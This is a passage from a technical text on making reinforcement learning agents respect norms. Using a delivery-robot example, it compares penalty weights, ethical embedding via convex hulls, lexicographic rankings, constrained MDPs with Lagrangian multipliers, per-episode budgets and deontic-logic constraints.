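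Discounting also changes the required penalty. With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 6.83 and the street 2.62, so a penalty applied on the first step must exceed 4.21. A penalty on the third step is itself discounted, so it must exceed about 4.3. At γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps away counts for only 35% as much as one committed now, so an agent that cannot avoid a violation has a reason to postpone it.

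Circumstances affect the required penalty more than either. Roadworks that cut the street's return to 1 raise it to more than 6, and a closed street raises it to more than 7. In general, the penalty must exceed the most the robot can gain by trespassing in any situation it may meet, and in a larger task nobody can work that out by looking at a map. Neufeld and colleagues found their penalties of 5, 50, 100 and 120 by trial and error, which requires training a new merchant for 5,000 episodes to test each guess. Some algorithms calculate the penalties instead, and another line of work uses a theorem prover to decide when to punish.

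## Calculating how large a penalty must be

The travelling merchant's designers had to retrain it for every penalty they tried. A designer can avoid this by recording what each policy earns and how often it breaks the norm separately. The restraining bolt adds the two together at every step, so the agent learns only from the total. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each objective its own reward, and the designer decides afterwards how much each one counts.

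### Two numbers for each route

Suppose the delivery robot has its task reward and, separately, a reward of −1 each time it enters the garden. The short route has the value vector (7, −1), which lists its expected return on each objective, and the street has (3, 0). Neither route is better on both objectives. To rank them, the designer can multiply each return by a weight and add the results, a method called linear scalarisation. Only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking, so the task can keep a weight of 1. If the norm has weight w, the short route scores 7 − w and the street scores 3. The weight w is the size of the norm penalty, so it must exceed 4 for the street to score higher.

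With more than two routes, the penalty needed depends on the compromises available. Suppose the norm counts every garden square the robot steps on, so the short route has the vector (7, −2). A third route takes 4 steps and crosses one corner square of the garden, which gives it the vector (6, −1). The short, corner and street routes now score 7 − 2w, 6 − w and 3. The robot takes the short route if w is below 1, the corner route if w is between 1 and 3, and the street if w is above 3. Without the corner route, any weight above 2 would keep the robot out of the garden. The corner route raises that threshold to 3 because switching from it to the street gives up a return of 3 to avoid one violation, while switching from the short route to the street gives up 4 to avoid two.

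If cutting the corner took 6 steps instead, its vector would be (4, −1) and no weight would make the robot take that route, because it beats the short route only if w is above 3 and the street only if w is below 1. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the convex hull as the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. The 6-step corner route is not in that set. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that a designer who tries one weight after another can find only policies on the hull. This does not hinder a designer who wants full compliance, because the best fully compliant policy is always on the hull.

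### Ethical embedding

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) turned this comparison into an algorithm with a proof. They first translate moral knowledge into rewards (reward specification), then find a weight for those rewards that makes every optimal policy of the combined task ethical (ethical embedding).

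*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) translates a moral value, such as civility, into rewards. It defines the value as a set of norms, which oblige, permit or prohibit actions, plus an evaluation function, which scores actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly in its favour). The function is needed because norms alone cannot express that some acts, such as giving to charity, are good but not obligatory. The agent receives −1 for every norm it violates and a positive reward, equal to the score, for a praiseworthy act. An act that is blameworthy but permitted earns 0, to avoid restricting the agent further.

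A policy is ethical if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as any policy can. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest task return among the ethical ones. Under this definition of ethical, an agent that obeys every norm but does no optional good is unethical, although the evaluation function was meant to capture acts that go beyond duty. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that the definition may seem too restrictive but defend it as necessary for their guarantees.

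The guarantees also require at least one ethical policy to exist, a condition linked to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Suppose two plant pots have blown over in the garden, and standing each one up earns 1 point of praise. No policy achieves both the fewest violations and the most praise, so the condition fails. The algorithm gives norms and praise the same weight, so entering the garden once and righting both pots has an ethical value of −1 + 2 = 1, while staying on the street has a value of 0. A larger shared weight would only increase the robot's incentive to trespass.

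### The least weight that works

If an ethical policy exists, a sufficient weight does too. Take any policy that falls short ethically but earns more on the task. It stops being the better choice once

w > (its task return − task return of the ethical-optimal policy) / (ethical value of the ethical-optimal policy − its ethical value)

For the short route, with one violation per visit, this ratio is (7 − 3) / (0 − (−1)) = 4. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any weight above it rules out all the unethical policies. Neufeld states the same result for a simpler version with a single compliance reward.

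Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrated the calculation with a small game. Garbage blocks an agent's path to a goal. The agent can push the garbage aside harmlessly, take it to a bin, or throw it at another agent. It receives a reward of 20 at the goal and −1 at other times, −10 for hitting the other agent, and 10 for using the bin. The convex hull contains three policies.

| Policy | Task return | Norm violations | Praise | Best when w is |
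|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears its path without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The thresholds follow from the ratio above: (4.67 − 2.27) / 10 = 0.24 and (2.27 − 0.59) / 2.4 = 0.7. A weight of 0.5 would therefore be enough to enforce the norm, but the weight has to exceed 0.7 for the agent to use the bin as well. The minimum weight depends on the scale of the moral rewards. In the 2022 version of the game, those rewards are 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, and the minimum weight is 7. The agent's bonus for using the bin has to exceed 7 in both versions.

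The 2022 article also presents a shortcut. As the weight rises, the last policy on the hull that the ethical-optimal policy overtakes is the one with the next-highest ethical value, so the algorithm needs to compare only these two. In the garden with three routes, the policy with the next-highest ethical value cuts the corner in 4 steps, and comparing it with the ethical-optimal policy is enough to give the threshold of 3.

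### Finding the convex hull

Every policy can be listed for a robot with three routes, but most tasks have far too many. The embedding algorithm instead uses convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan proposed in 2008. Ordinary value iteration calculates optimal values from a known model of the environment. It starts with a rough value for each state and repeatedly replaces it with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. The convex hull version, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains, stores a set of vectors for each action in each state, so it holds the optimal Q-values for all possible weights at once.

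Each update has four parts:

1. Take the set of vectors for the next state, multiply it by γ and add the reward vector for the current step.
2. If chance decides the next state, multiply each possible state's set by its probability and add every vector in one set to every vector in the others.
3. Merge the sets for all the actions available.
4. Delete the vectors that are not best for any weight.

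For example, once the robot is in the garden, the rest of its trip is worth (8, 0). The step into the garden adds (−1, −1), which gives (7, −1). The algorithm merges this with (3, 0) for taking the street and (0, 0) for giving up. It then deletes (0, 0), because (3, 0) is better at any weight, and keeps the other two. If the trip began one step earlier, the set at that starting point would be (6, −1) and (2, 0).

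### What the guarantee depends on

The proof applies to the optimal policy in the designer's model. The agent still has to learn that policy, and it can break norms while it does. In the civility game, an agent using Q-learning settled on taking the garbage to the bin within 1,500 episodes. The proof also cannot show that the moral rewards describe the right norms, because the rewards are among its premises.

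An error in the model can make the calculated penalty too small. If the model leaves out roadworks that require a penalty of more than 6, the algorithm returns a penalty just above 4, and the robot trespasses when the roadworks begin. To prevent this, the designer has to include the roadworks among the model's possible starting states.

Choosing the smallest sufficient weight makes such errors more likely to affect the robot's behavior. With a weight of 4.01, the two routes differ by only 0.01, so a small mistake in the robot's estimates can send it through the garden. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) justifies this choice as a way to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible. But in theory, every weight above the threshold leads to the same optimal policies, so a designer can double the calculated value as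 a safety margin without changing what an ideal agent does.

A more basic objection is that the algorithm makes the learning unnecessary. Calculating the weight requires knowing the transition probabilities and finding the ethical-optimal policy, which a designer who controls the agent could install directly. The calculation makes more sense when one party designs the environment and another supplies the learner, which is how Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues present it. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the idea to environments with several learners.

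### Ranking norms that conflict

Most societies have more than one moral value, and an agent cannot always satisfy them all. In 2018, Kasenberg and Scheutz handled conflicts between norms by giving each norm a weight and having the agent keep the weighted total of violations low. But if one norm has a fixed weight of 10 and another has a fixed weight of 1, eleven violations of the second outweigh one violation of the first. A lexicographic order prevents this, because a lower-ranked norm counts only when options tie on all higher-ranked ones.

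Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, proved that for any finite MDP, some set of weights reproduces the choice a lexicographic order would make. With two objectives, the smallest possible loss on the higher one among deterministic policies is positive, and the largest possible gain on the lower one is finite. A large enough weight on the higher objective therefore makes any loss on it outweigh any gain on the lower one. The same argument then applies to the weighted sum of these two objectives and a third, and so on.

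They give an example with four actions and three objectives. The third objective ranks highest, then the first, then the second.

| Action | Rewards | Score with weights (10, 1, 100) | Score with weights (3, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₃ | (4, 3, 8) | 843 | 47 |
| a₂ | (1, −2, 8) | 808 | 33 |
| a₄ | (5, 3, 2) | 253 | 26 |
| a₁ | (5, 4, −1) | −46 | 15 |

Actions a₃ and a₂ tie on the third objective, and a₃ does better on the first. Both sets of weights rank the actions correctly, so the weights can be much closer together than the word "priority" implies.

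When there are several weights to find, the algorithm uses linear programming, a standard method for minimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints, instead of dividing one difference by another. Each constraint requires the ethical policy to score higher than another policy on the hull by at least a small margin ε. The agent's own goal, which the paper treats as the value of "achievement", keeps a weight of 1. Achievement may rank above some moral values but never above all of them.

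The paper's main test uses a simulated car that has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement. Each collision gives a reward of −10 for safety, and each bump gives −10 for comfort. The hull contains 14 policies. The ethical policy scores 6 for achievement and 0 for both comfort and safety, because it avoids all bumps and collisions. The policy that maximizes achievement alone scores 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety. The algorithm returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety.

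Safety thus has the smallest weight although it ranks highest. The penalty is 5.5 for a collision and 7.5 for a bump, so a car that had to choose between them would hit the pedestrian. The weights work on this map because one route avoids both, and they only have to make that route the best. If the car had been forced to choose on the way to its destination, the algorithm would have calculated different weights. It would therefore be a mistake to infer the ranking from the weights or to reuse them on another map. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, a later journal article by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), also reports that the ethical behaviour of such a car changes with the ranking of its values.

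### Ordered normative restraining bolts

Neufeld and colleagues applied this method to the restraining bolt in their 2025 paper. In an ordered normative restraining bolt, the designer writes a violation specification for each norm and ranks the norms, but doesn't set any penalties. Each norm becomes an objective with a reward of −1 per violation, and an algorithm calculates the weights. This removes some of the manual work in ethical embedding, where the designer writes the moral reward function directly. The automata also allow norms to have deadlines.

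The first two of the paper's four theorems deal with norms that do not conflict. A maximally compliant policy is optimal for every norm at once, and it minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. Such a policy exists if every state has at least one action that is best for all the norms together.

The other two theorems cover conflicts between norms. Prioritised compliance policies are those left after a process of elimination that keeps only the policies that are best for the highest-ranked norm, then those among them that are best for the next norm, and so on. At least one policy always remains, even when the norms conflict. With the calculated weights, any policy that is optimal for the combined reward is a prioritised compliance policy.

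Discounting weakens these results a little. With γ = 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count as 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96, less than one violation now. An agent that minimises the discounted count would therefore commit two violations then rather than one now. The count is also averaged over episodes. A weighted sum therefore gives the same expected penalty to a policy that breaks a norm once in each of ten episodes and one that breaks it ten times in one episode and never in the other nine, provided the violations are discounted equally. Neither problem arises if the agent can avoid violations altogether.

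To find the penalties r₁ to r_N for N norms, the algorithm solves this linear program:

minimise r₁ + … + r_N

subject to w · V*(s) ≥ w · V(s) + ε and every rᵢ > 0

Here V* is the value vector of the prioritised compliance policy, V is that of any other policy on the hull, and w contains the penalties followed by a 1 for the task. The first constraint must hold for every such V and every possible starting state s. For the garden, it becomes 3 ≥ 7 − r + ε, so the smallest penalty that works is r = 4 + ε.

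The 2023 program for the car instead minimises the total score of the ethical policy. The ethical policy has no collisions or bumps, so its score is 6 whatever the weights for comfort and safety, and minimising it does not keep the weights small in that example. Minimising the sum of the penalties, as Neufeld and colleagues do, fixes this.

### The merchant's calculated penalties

Neufeld and colleagues tested the ordered bolt on the merchant in three tests. In the first, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, with lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas. The only route to the market crossed a dangerous area. When the merchant had only the norm against entering dangerous areas, it circled near its home until the episode ended. With both norms, it crossed that area and reached the market in time, but avoided a second dangerous area where it could have collected more resources.

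The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. As with the car, the higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty. A merchant that stays at home incurs only the 15.5 penalty, so the penalties alone would keep it there. It sets out because it also earns money by trading. If market prices fell far enough, these penalties would no longer enforce the ranking and would need recalculating.

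The second test repeated the contrary-to-duty case, in which a merchant attacked in a dangerous area must give up its goods. The experimenters again forced the merchant to move towards the market. The algorithm set the penalties at 2.9 for entering the area and 67.7 for refusing to give up the goods, a little over half of the 5 and 120 the researchers had found by trial and error. The merchant behaved as it had under the higher penalties.

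The ban on dangerous areas is the same in both tests, but its penalty is 57.5 in the first and 2.9 in the second. The second penalty is probably smaller because a merchant that enters a dangerous area in that test also loses its goods, which is a strong deterrent by itself. The right size for a penalty depends on the task and the other norms in force, so a designer cannot calculate it once for each norm and reuse it everywhere.

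In the third test, the rules changed during the episode. At first the merchant was not allowed to take wood, and the calculated penalty for doing so was 88.1. After 15 steps, a new exception allowed it to take wood if it had none yet. It passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and then left the other trees alone.

### Suspending a norm without relearning

The merchant could respond to the new exception because it had learned a separate set of Q-values for each norm. At every step it adds up the weighted Q-values for the task and the norms in force. The designer suspends a norm by setting its term to zero. Neufeld and colleagues note that the weights may then need recalculating, but the convex hull does not.

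However, this may not produce the best behaviour, because the Q-values come from a policy trained with the norm in force. Suppose the penalty is 7 for each of the two garden squares on the short route. From the first square, going on is worth 8 − 7 = 1 and turning back to take the street is worth −1 + 3 = 2, so the robot learns to turn back. The task value it learns for stepping into the garden is then −1 − 1 + 3 = 1. If the owner later lifts the ban, the robot compares 1 with the street's 3 and still takes the street, although the garden would now bring 7. It would need more training to learn this. Taking wood needs only one forbidden action, so this problem did not arise in the merchant test.

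### Why two norms took two and a half hours

Calculating the penalties for the sunset and danger norms took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor, with up to 256 GB of memory, even though the merchant's world is a small grid. The calculation happens only once, before training, but the computation it requires grows extremely fast with the size of the task.

In the worst case, the hull has a vector for every deterministic policy. An agent with 4 actions in each of 20 states has 4²⁰ policies, about a trillion. Adding the automata for two norms, with three states each, turns the 20 states into 180, and the number of policies rises to 4¹⁸⁰, which has 109 digits. Real hulls are far smaller, such as the car's, with 14 policies, and the algorithm can ignore combinations of states that the agent can never reach. Random events still make every update require a lot of computation. If chance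 leads to one of two states with 50 vectors each, the algorithm has to form up to 2,500 sums and decide which to keep.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured how computation time grows with the number of objectives in WalkRoom, an artificial grid world with one dimension per objective. With 7 squares along each dimension, finding the hull took about 6 seconds for four objectives, 49 for five, 696 for six and 17,272, or nearly five hours, for seven. Each extra objective multiplied the number of states by 7, but the time grew by factors of about 8, 14 and 25. Picking out the ethical policy and solving the linear program took a few thousandths of a second.

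These methods also need a table with an entry for every state, so they do not apply directly to agents that use neural networks to process camera images or other complex inputs. Neufeld and colleagues name both the amount of computation required and the extension to deep reinforcement learning as open problems.

### Thresholds instead of weights

An agent can also follow a ranking of norms without turning it into weights. In thresholded lexicographic learning, the agent keeps separate Q-values for each objective, and the designer sets a threshold for each norm, such as one expected violation. The agent goes through the norms from highest rank to lowest, discarding the actions that fail to meet each threshold, then picks the remaining action with the best task value. If no remaining action meets a threshold, it keeps the ones that come closest. The architecture that Alcaraz adopted from Neufeld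 works this way.

In the garden with the slow corner route, the three vectors are (7, −2), (4, −1) and (3, 0). With a threshold of −1, the robot discards the short route and cuts the corner, which no weight could have made it do. With a threshold of 0, it takes the street, and would do so even during roadworks, because the street's return plays no part in the decision to discard the routes through the garden. The designer doesn't need a convex hull or a model of the environment. The threshold is also easier to explain to the garden's owner than a weight, because it is measured in violations.

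Thresholds make learning harder to analyse. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use weighted sums, despite their limitations, because these preserve the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Q-learning relies on this equation, so its usual proof of convergence doesn't automatically extend to an agent that chooses by thresholds. Estimation errors can also change what the agent chooses. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the robot correctly estimates that giving up would cause no violations. If noise in training puts its estimate for the street at −0.01, it rules out the street and gives up. A slightly looser threshold avoids this, but risks allowing real violations that are rare.

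Another problem is that Q-values exclude past violations. A robot with a threshold of −1 that has just stepped on one garden square can step on another, because its expected number of future violations is again within the limit. To cap the total per trip, the designer has to add a count of past violations to the robot's state or impose the limit on the policy as a whole.

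## Setting limits on violations instead of prices

A constrained MDP limits a policy's overall violations instead of checking a threshold at every step. The designer chooses an acceptable number of violations, and the learning algorithm finds a penalty that keeps the agent within that limit.

### Maximising the return within a limit

In a constrained MDP, every step has a cost as well as a reward. For a norm, the cost can be 1 when the agent breaks it and 0 otherwise. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost, which is then the average number of violations per episode. The agent has to solve this problem:

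maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

With several norms, each has its own cost and its own limit, and the policy has to respect all of them.

Suppose the limit for the garden is 0.25 violations per delivery. Always crossing exceeds the limit, since C is then 1, while always taking the street leaves the allowance unused. The robot does better by crossing at random with probability p. Its expected return is then 7p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 4p, and its expected number of violations is p. Since p can be at most 0.25, the best policy crosses the garden in a quarter of deliveries and earns 4.0 on average.

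An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a constrained MDP often does not. This causes problems for the standard way of solving constrained MDPs.

### How the limit sets the penalty

The standard method combines the return and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

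L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The number λ, called the multiplier, is never negative. For any given policy, the worst-case λ is the one that makes L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy stays within the limit, the smallest value of L is R(π), reached at λ = 0. The policy with the highest worst-case value of L is therefore the best policy within the limit.

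Algorithms reverse the order by first finding the best policy for a given λ, then looking for the λ at which that best value is lowest. This changes the answer in many optimisation problems, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite a proof that the optimal value stays the same in constrained MDPs. The reversal helps because λd is the same for every policy, so with λ fixed the agent only has to maximise R(π) − λC(π), the task reward with a norm penalty of λ. An ordinary learning algorithm can do this.

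After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

Here Ĉ is the average number of violations per episode in the batch, and η is a step size. The penalty rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this fall lets the agent focus again on the main reward and any other limits.

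For the garden, L is 7 − 0.75λ if the robot always crosses and 3 + 0.25λ if it always takes the street. At λ = 4, both equal 4.0, the return of the best policy within the limit. The robot finds this value of λ by experience, whereas ethical embedding calculated the same threshold from a full model of the environment.

Suppose the penalty λ starts at 0, η is 0.6, and the robot learns the best route for the current penalty before each update. It trespasses in every episode of the first nine batches, and each batch adds 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 to the penalty, which reaches 4.05. The robot then takes the street for one batch, and the penalty drops by 0.15 to 3.90. Another batch of trespassing raises it to 4.35, and three batches on the street bring it back to 3.90. This cycle then repeats, so the robot trespasses in one batch out of four. With a smaller η, the penalty swings less and settles at 4.

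### Why training does not end with the right policy

At a penalty of exactly 4, the two routes are equally good, and so is any mixture of them. No fixed penalty makes crossing in a quarter of episodes the single best policy. The robot stays within the limit only because the penalty keeps changing during training. If the designer stops training, the robot will either always trespass or never trespass.

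Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a hub between them. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the hub as often as it can and never meets its quotas. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the corresponding region forever. If both are exactly 1, all policies score equally.

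One solution is to train a single policy that takes the multipliers as part of its state, and to keep updating the multipliers after training. Each multiplier records how far the agent has fallen short of a requirement so far. As long as the updates continue, the agent's behaviour over time provably meets the requirements and comes close to the best possible reward. After trespassing, a delivery robot built this way would take the street until its average rate of trespassing was back within the limit.

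The proof assumes that some policy does strictly better than the limit requires. A limit of zero violations breaks this assumption, because no policy can commit fewer than zero. The update still works in the garden example, where the penalty rises past 4 and the robot stays on the street. But with d = 0 the penalty can never fall, and each trespass during random exploration raises it further.

Despite these difficulties, *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant in safe reinforcement learning without a model of the environment, and some language model developers use them too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that the usual versions oscillate and often break their limits. One cause is that the policy responds late to changes in the multiplier.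 In an experiment by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the multiplier passed its critical value after about 382,000 training runs, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. Zhang and colleagues reduced violations by up to 74% using a controller, borrowed from engineering, that compensates for disturbances.

Letting an agent observe the norm's state also helps. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes limits with automata, much as the restraining bolt does, and compares Lagrangian agents that can observe the automaton's state with agents that cannot. Observing the state often cut the rate of violations, by anywhere from almost half to a factor of ten.

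### A test on moral dilemmas

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared limiting violations of moral norms with penalising them. Its 98 small grid worlds are variations on the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. Norms such as "minimise the number of humans harmed" are ranked, and violating one carries far more weight than violating all lower-ranked norms combined.

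All the learners used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training neural networks, or a related algorithm. One subtracted the moral cost from its reward at a fixed rate. Another used the Lagrangian method, and a third used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher-ranked norms count for more.

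| Learner | Score on the standard lever dilemma |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.935 |
| CPO | 0.890 |
| Random actions | 0.297 |
| PPO without moral costs | 0.037 |
| Lagrangian | 0.024 |

The fixed penalty scored best in all 14 combinations of dilemma and ranking that Rosen and colleagues report. The Lagrangian agent did worse than random actions in 13 of them.

Part of the explanation may be that a limit does not suit a dilemma. If somebody will be hurt whatever the agent does, a limit of zero is impossible to meet, and a looser limit gives the agent no reason to save anyone once it is within that limit. A penalty always favours less harm. Rosen and colleagues also call their penalty "expert reward shaping", so it probably owes some of its success to the expert who set it. CPO's much better results suggest that the problem lies in the Lagrangian update as well as in the use of a limit.

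### A quota of trespasses

Under the limit of 0.25, the best policy uses the whole allowance, because each trespass is worth 4. The robot therefore deliberately crosses on a quarter of ordinary days, even though the street is open.

Engineers accept failure rates, often because they have to. Suppose gusts of wind blow the robot into the garden on 2% of its trips along the street. A limit of zero is then unattainable, so a designer might allow 5% to be safe. The robot will use the margin to trespass deliberately on about 3% of trips, because the constrained MDP counts unavoidable and deliberate violations alike.

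A limit on the average also doesn't control how violations are divided among the owners. If the robot serves four houses equally often, the limit of 0.25 allows it to cross one house's garden on every visit there and never cross the other three. It will do this if crossing that garden saves more steps than crossing any of the others. To protect each owner, the designer needs a separate limit for each garden.

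### Judging the average or judging each episode

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* argues that average limits suit quantities that even out over time, such as power or bandwidth, but not harm. An average limit lets an agent offset one bad episode with many clean ones, even though the clean episodes do nothing for a creature hurt in the bad one.

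The difference lies in when the designer's judgement applies. Let G be the pair of totals for one episode, its return and its violations, and let u be a utility function that turns such a pair into a single number. The designer can average first and then judge, or judge each episode and then average:

- utility of the expected return: u(E[G])
- expectation of the utility: E[u(G)]

If u is a weighted sum, u(G) = w · G, the expected utility equals the utility of the expected return, because E[w · G] = w · E[G]. With a penalty of 4 per violation, the robot that crosses the garden in a quarter of episodes averages a return of 4.0 and 0.25 violations, for a utility of 4.0 − 4 × 0.25 = 3. Scoring each episode separately gives 7 − 4 = 3 for a garden trip and 3 for a street trip, so the average is also 3. A fixed penalty therefore cannot represent a concern about individual episodes.

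Now let u equal the return if violations are at most 0.25, and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Utility of the expected return | Expectation of the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Street every time | 3 | 3 |
| Garden in a quarter of episodes | 4.0 | 2.25 |
| Garden every time | 0 | 0 |

Under the first criterion, the robot should trespass in a quarter of episodes. Under the second, each trip through the garden counts as zero, so the mixed policy has an expected value of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 and the robot should always take the street.

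### Training an agent on a budget for each episode

To train an agent on the second criterion, the same paper uses a utility with a gate. In simplified form it is

u = g(v) × return − c × v

where v is the number of violations so far, c is a small charge for each one, and g(v) is close to 1 while v is within the budget and close to 0 beyond it. Take the garden with the 4-step corner route, a budget of one garden square per trip, and c = 1. The street is worth 3, the corner route 6 − 1 = 5, and the short route, which uses two squares, about −2. The robot cuts the corner but goes no further.

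A learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, but u measures the utility of a whole episode. The trainer therefore rewards the agent after each step with the change in u, calculated from the totals accrued so far. When these rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, but here the final value, the utility of the episode, remains. The cancellation is exact only without discounting.

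The trainer also adds the running totals of return and violations to the agent's observation, because the agent needs them to choose correctly. Suppose the route passes two gardens. At the second, the robot may cut the corner if it kept off the first, but should not if it has already reached its limit on violations. It stands on the same square in both cases, so it needs the totals to tell them apart.

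An agent can still exceed a budget in this form. In the example, any episode over budget scores about −2 regardless of its return, so a robot that has to deliver will break the budget if every compliant route returns less than −2. An agent can also exceed its budget by chance. In the paper's tests in Craftax, a survival game, an agent with a budget of one violation exceeded it in 0.4% of episodes.

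*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) connects such budgets to a limit on the probability of a bad episode. If an agent could gain at most 4 in average reward by ignoring its budget, and every episode over budget carries a penalty of at least 400, the best policy exceeds the budget in at most 4/400 = 1% of episodes. If it did so more often, the penalties would outweigh everything it could gain.

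### Obligations as constraints

A limit can be a moral test that the agent's policy must pass, rather than a number of violations. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021), the agent completes its task as well as it can using only policies that pass such a test. The paper presents tests based on divine command theory, prima facie duties (duties that hold unless a weightier one overrides them) and virtue ethics, and tries them in driving simulations. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses an obligation written in deontic logic as the test.

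Their logic, expected act utilitarianism, belongs to the stit family, short for "sees to it that". Its basic formula is "the agent ought to see to it that φ". The agent has this obligation if φ holds whenever it takes an optimal action, meaning one with the highest expected value. In an MDP, an obligation is whatever comes true under an optimal policy for some reward.

The reward that determines the robot's obligations cannot be the delivery fee, or the robot would be obliged to trespass. Makarova and Abbas therefore suppose a second, moral reward that nobody writes down. The designer states the obligation φ directly, and the agent maximises its task reward among the policies that make φ true. They acknowledge that this is circular, since the logic is meant to derive obligations from values, but the designer has already supplied the obligation. Their main proof does not use the stit part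 of the logic, and the algorithm would work equally well for a designer who rejected utilitarianism.

The formula φ is in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which describes how likely a course of events is. For the garden it could be

P≥0.85(¬garden U delivered)

which means that with probability at least 0.85, the robot stays out of the garden until it has delivered. Makarova and Abbas consider only policies that take a fixed action in each state, so the robot cannot use up the remaining 15% by tossing a coin. It can still choose a path along an icy verge from which it slips into the garden one time in ten.

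The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula, then goes through the states one at a time:

1. Calculate the probability that the current policy will satisfy the formula from each state onwards.
2. For each action available in the state, average these probabilities over the states it may lead to.
3. Discard the actions for which the result is below the required probability.
4. Of the remaining actions, take the one with the highest task value if it improves the policy.

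The search ends when a full pass changes nothing. When the formula can no longer come true, the algorithm permits every action, so a robot already in the garden has no obligations. A duty to close the gate would need a separate formula.

According to the paper's theorem, the final policy satisfies the obligation, and no permitted change in a single state would improve it. The first claim seems doubtful for the algorithm as it stands. Suppose ice at the first corner sends the robot into the garden on 10% of trips, whatever it does. Further on, it can choose between a safe path and a faster one with another 10% risk. From that point, the faster path keeps the robot out of the garden with probability 0.9, which passes the test of 0.85. Over the whole trip, however, the probability is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Rechecking the probability from the starting state after each change would fix this.

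The second half of the theorem guarantees only a local optimum, because reaching the best policy may require two changes, the first of which would break the obligation on its own. In a grid world with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best policy was worth 78.71. Makarova and Abbas let the algorithm try random permitted actions to escape local optima. On a harder formula, which required the robot to avoid a hazard until it reached a goal, the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. The tests used only this world and one with four states, and the method requires knowing all the transition probabilities.

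### What each method asks of the designer

A penalty sets how much task reward offsets one violation, so the designer has to recalculate it when the task changes. A limit stays the same because it is just a number of violations or a probability. If the company multiplies all the robot's rewards by ten, a penalty of 5 no longer works, but a limit of 0.25 still does, because the multiplier rises to 40 during training. If roadworks cut the street's return to 1, the multiplier rises to 6.

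In exchange, the designer gives up control over how much reward the agent may sacrifice to comply. A robot with a penalty of 5 will sacrifice at most 5 to avoid a violation. Under a limit of zero, it will accept any detour, which is reasonable if the norm protects lives and less so if it protects a lawn from a robot carrying urgent medicine. The limit also has to be attainable. If the only way to the door leads through the garden and the robot has to deliver, no policy satisfies a limit of 0.25, and the multiplier rises forever. The same happens when two norms conflict and their limits cannot both be met, and a constrained MDP has no ranking of norms to determine which limit to relax.

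The multiplier measures how much the average return would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. At λ = 4, allowing one more trespass in every hundred deliveries would raise it by 0.04. If the multiplier settled at 400 instead, the designer would know that the norm was greatly reducing the return in this environment and could decide whether to keep the limit.

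## Checking actions with a separate norm reasoner

Penalties and limits give the robot a reason to stay out of the garden, while an action filter regiments the norm by removing the option of entering. How well the filter works depends on its information about the norms and the robot's surroundings.

### Shields

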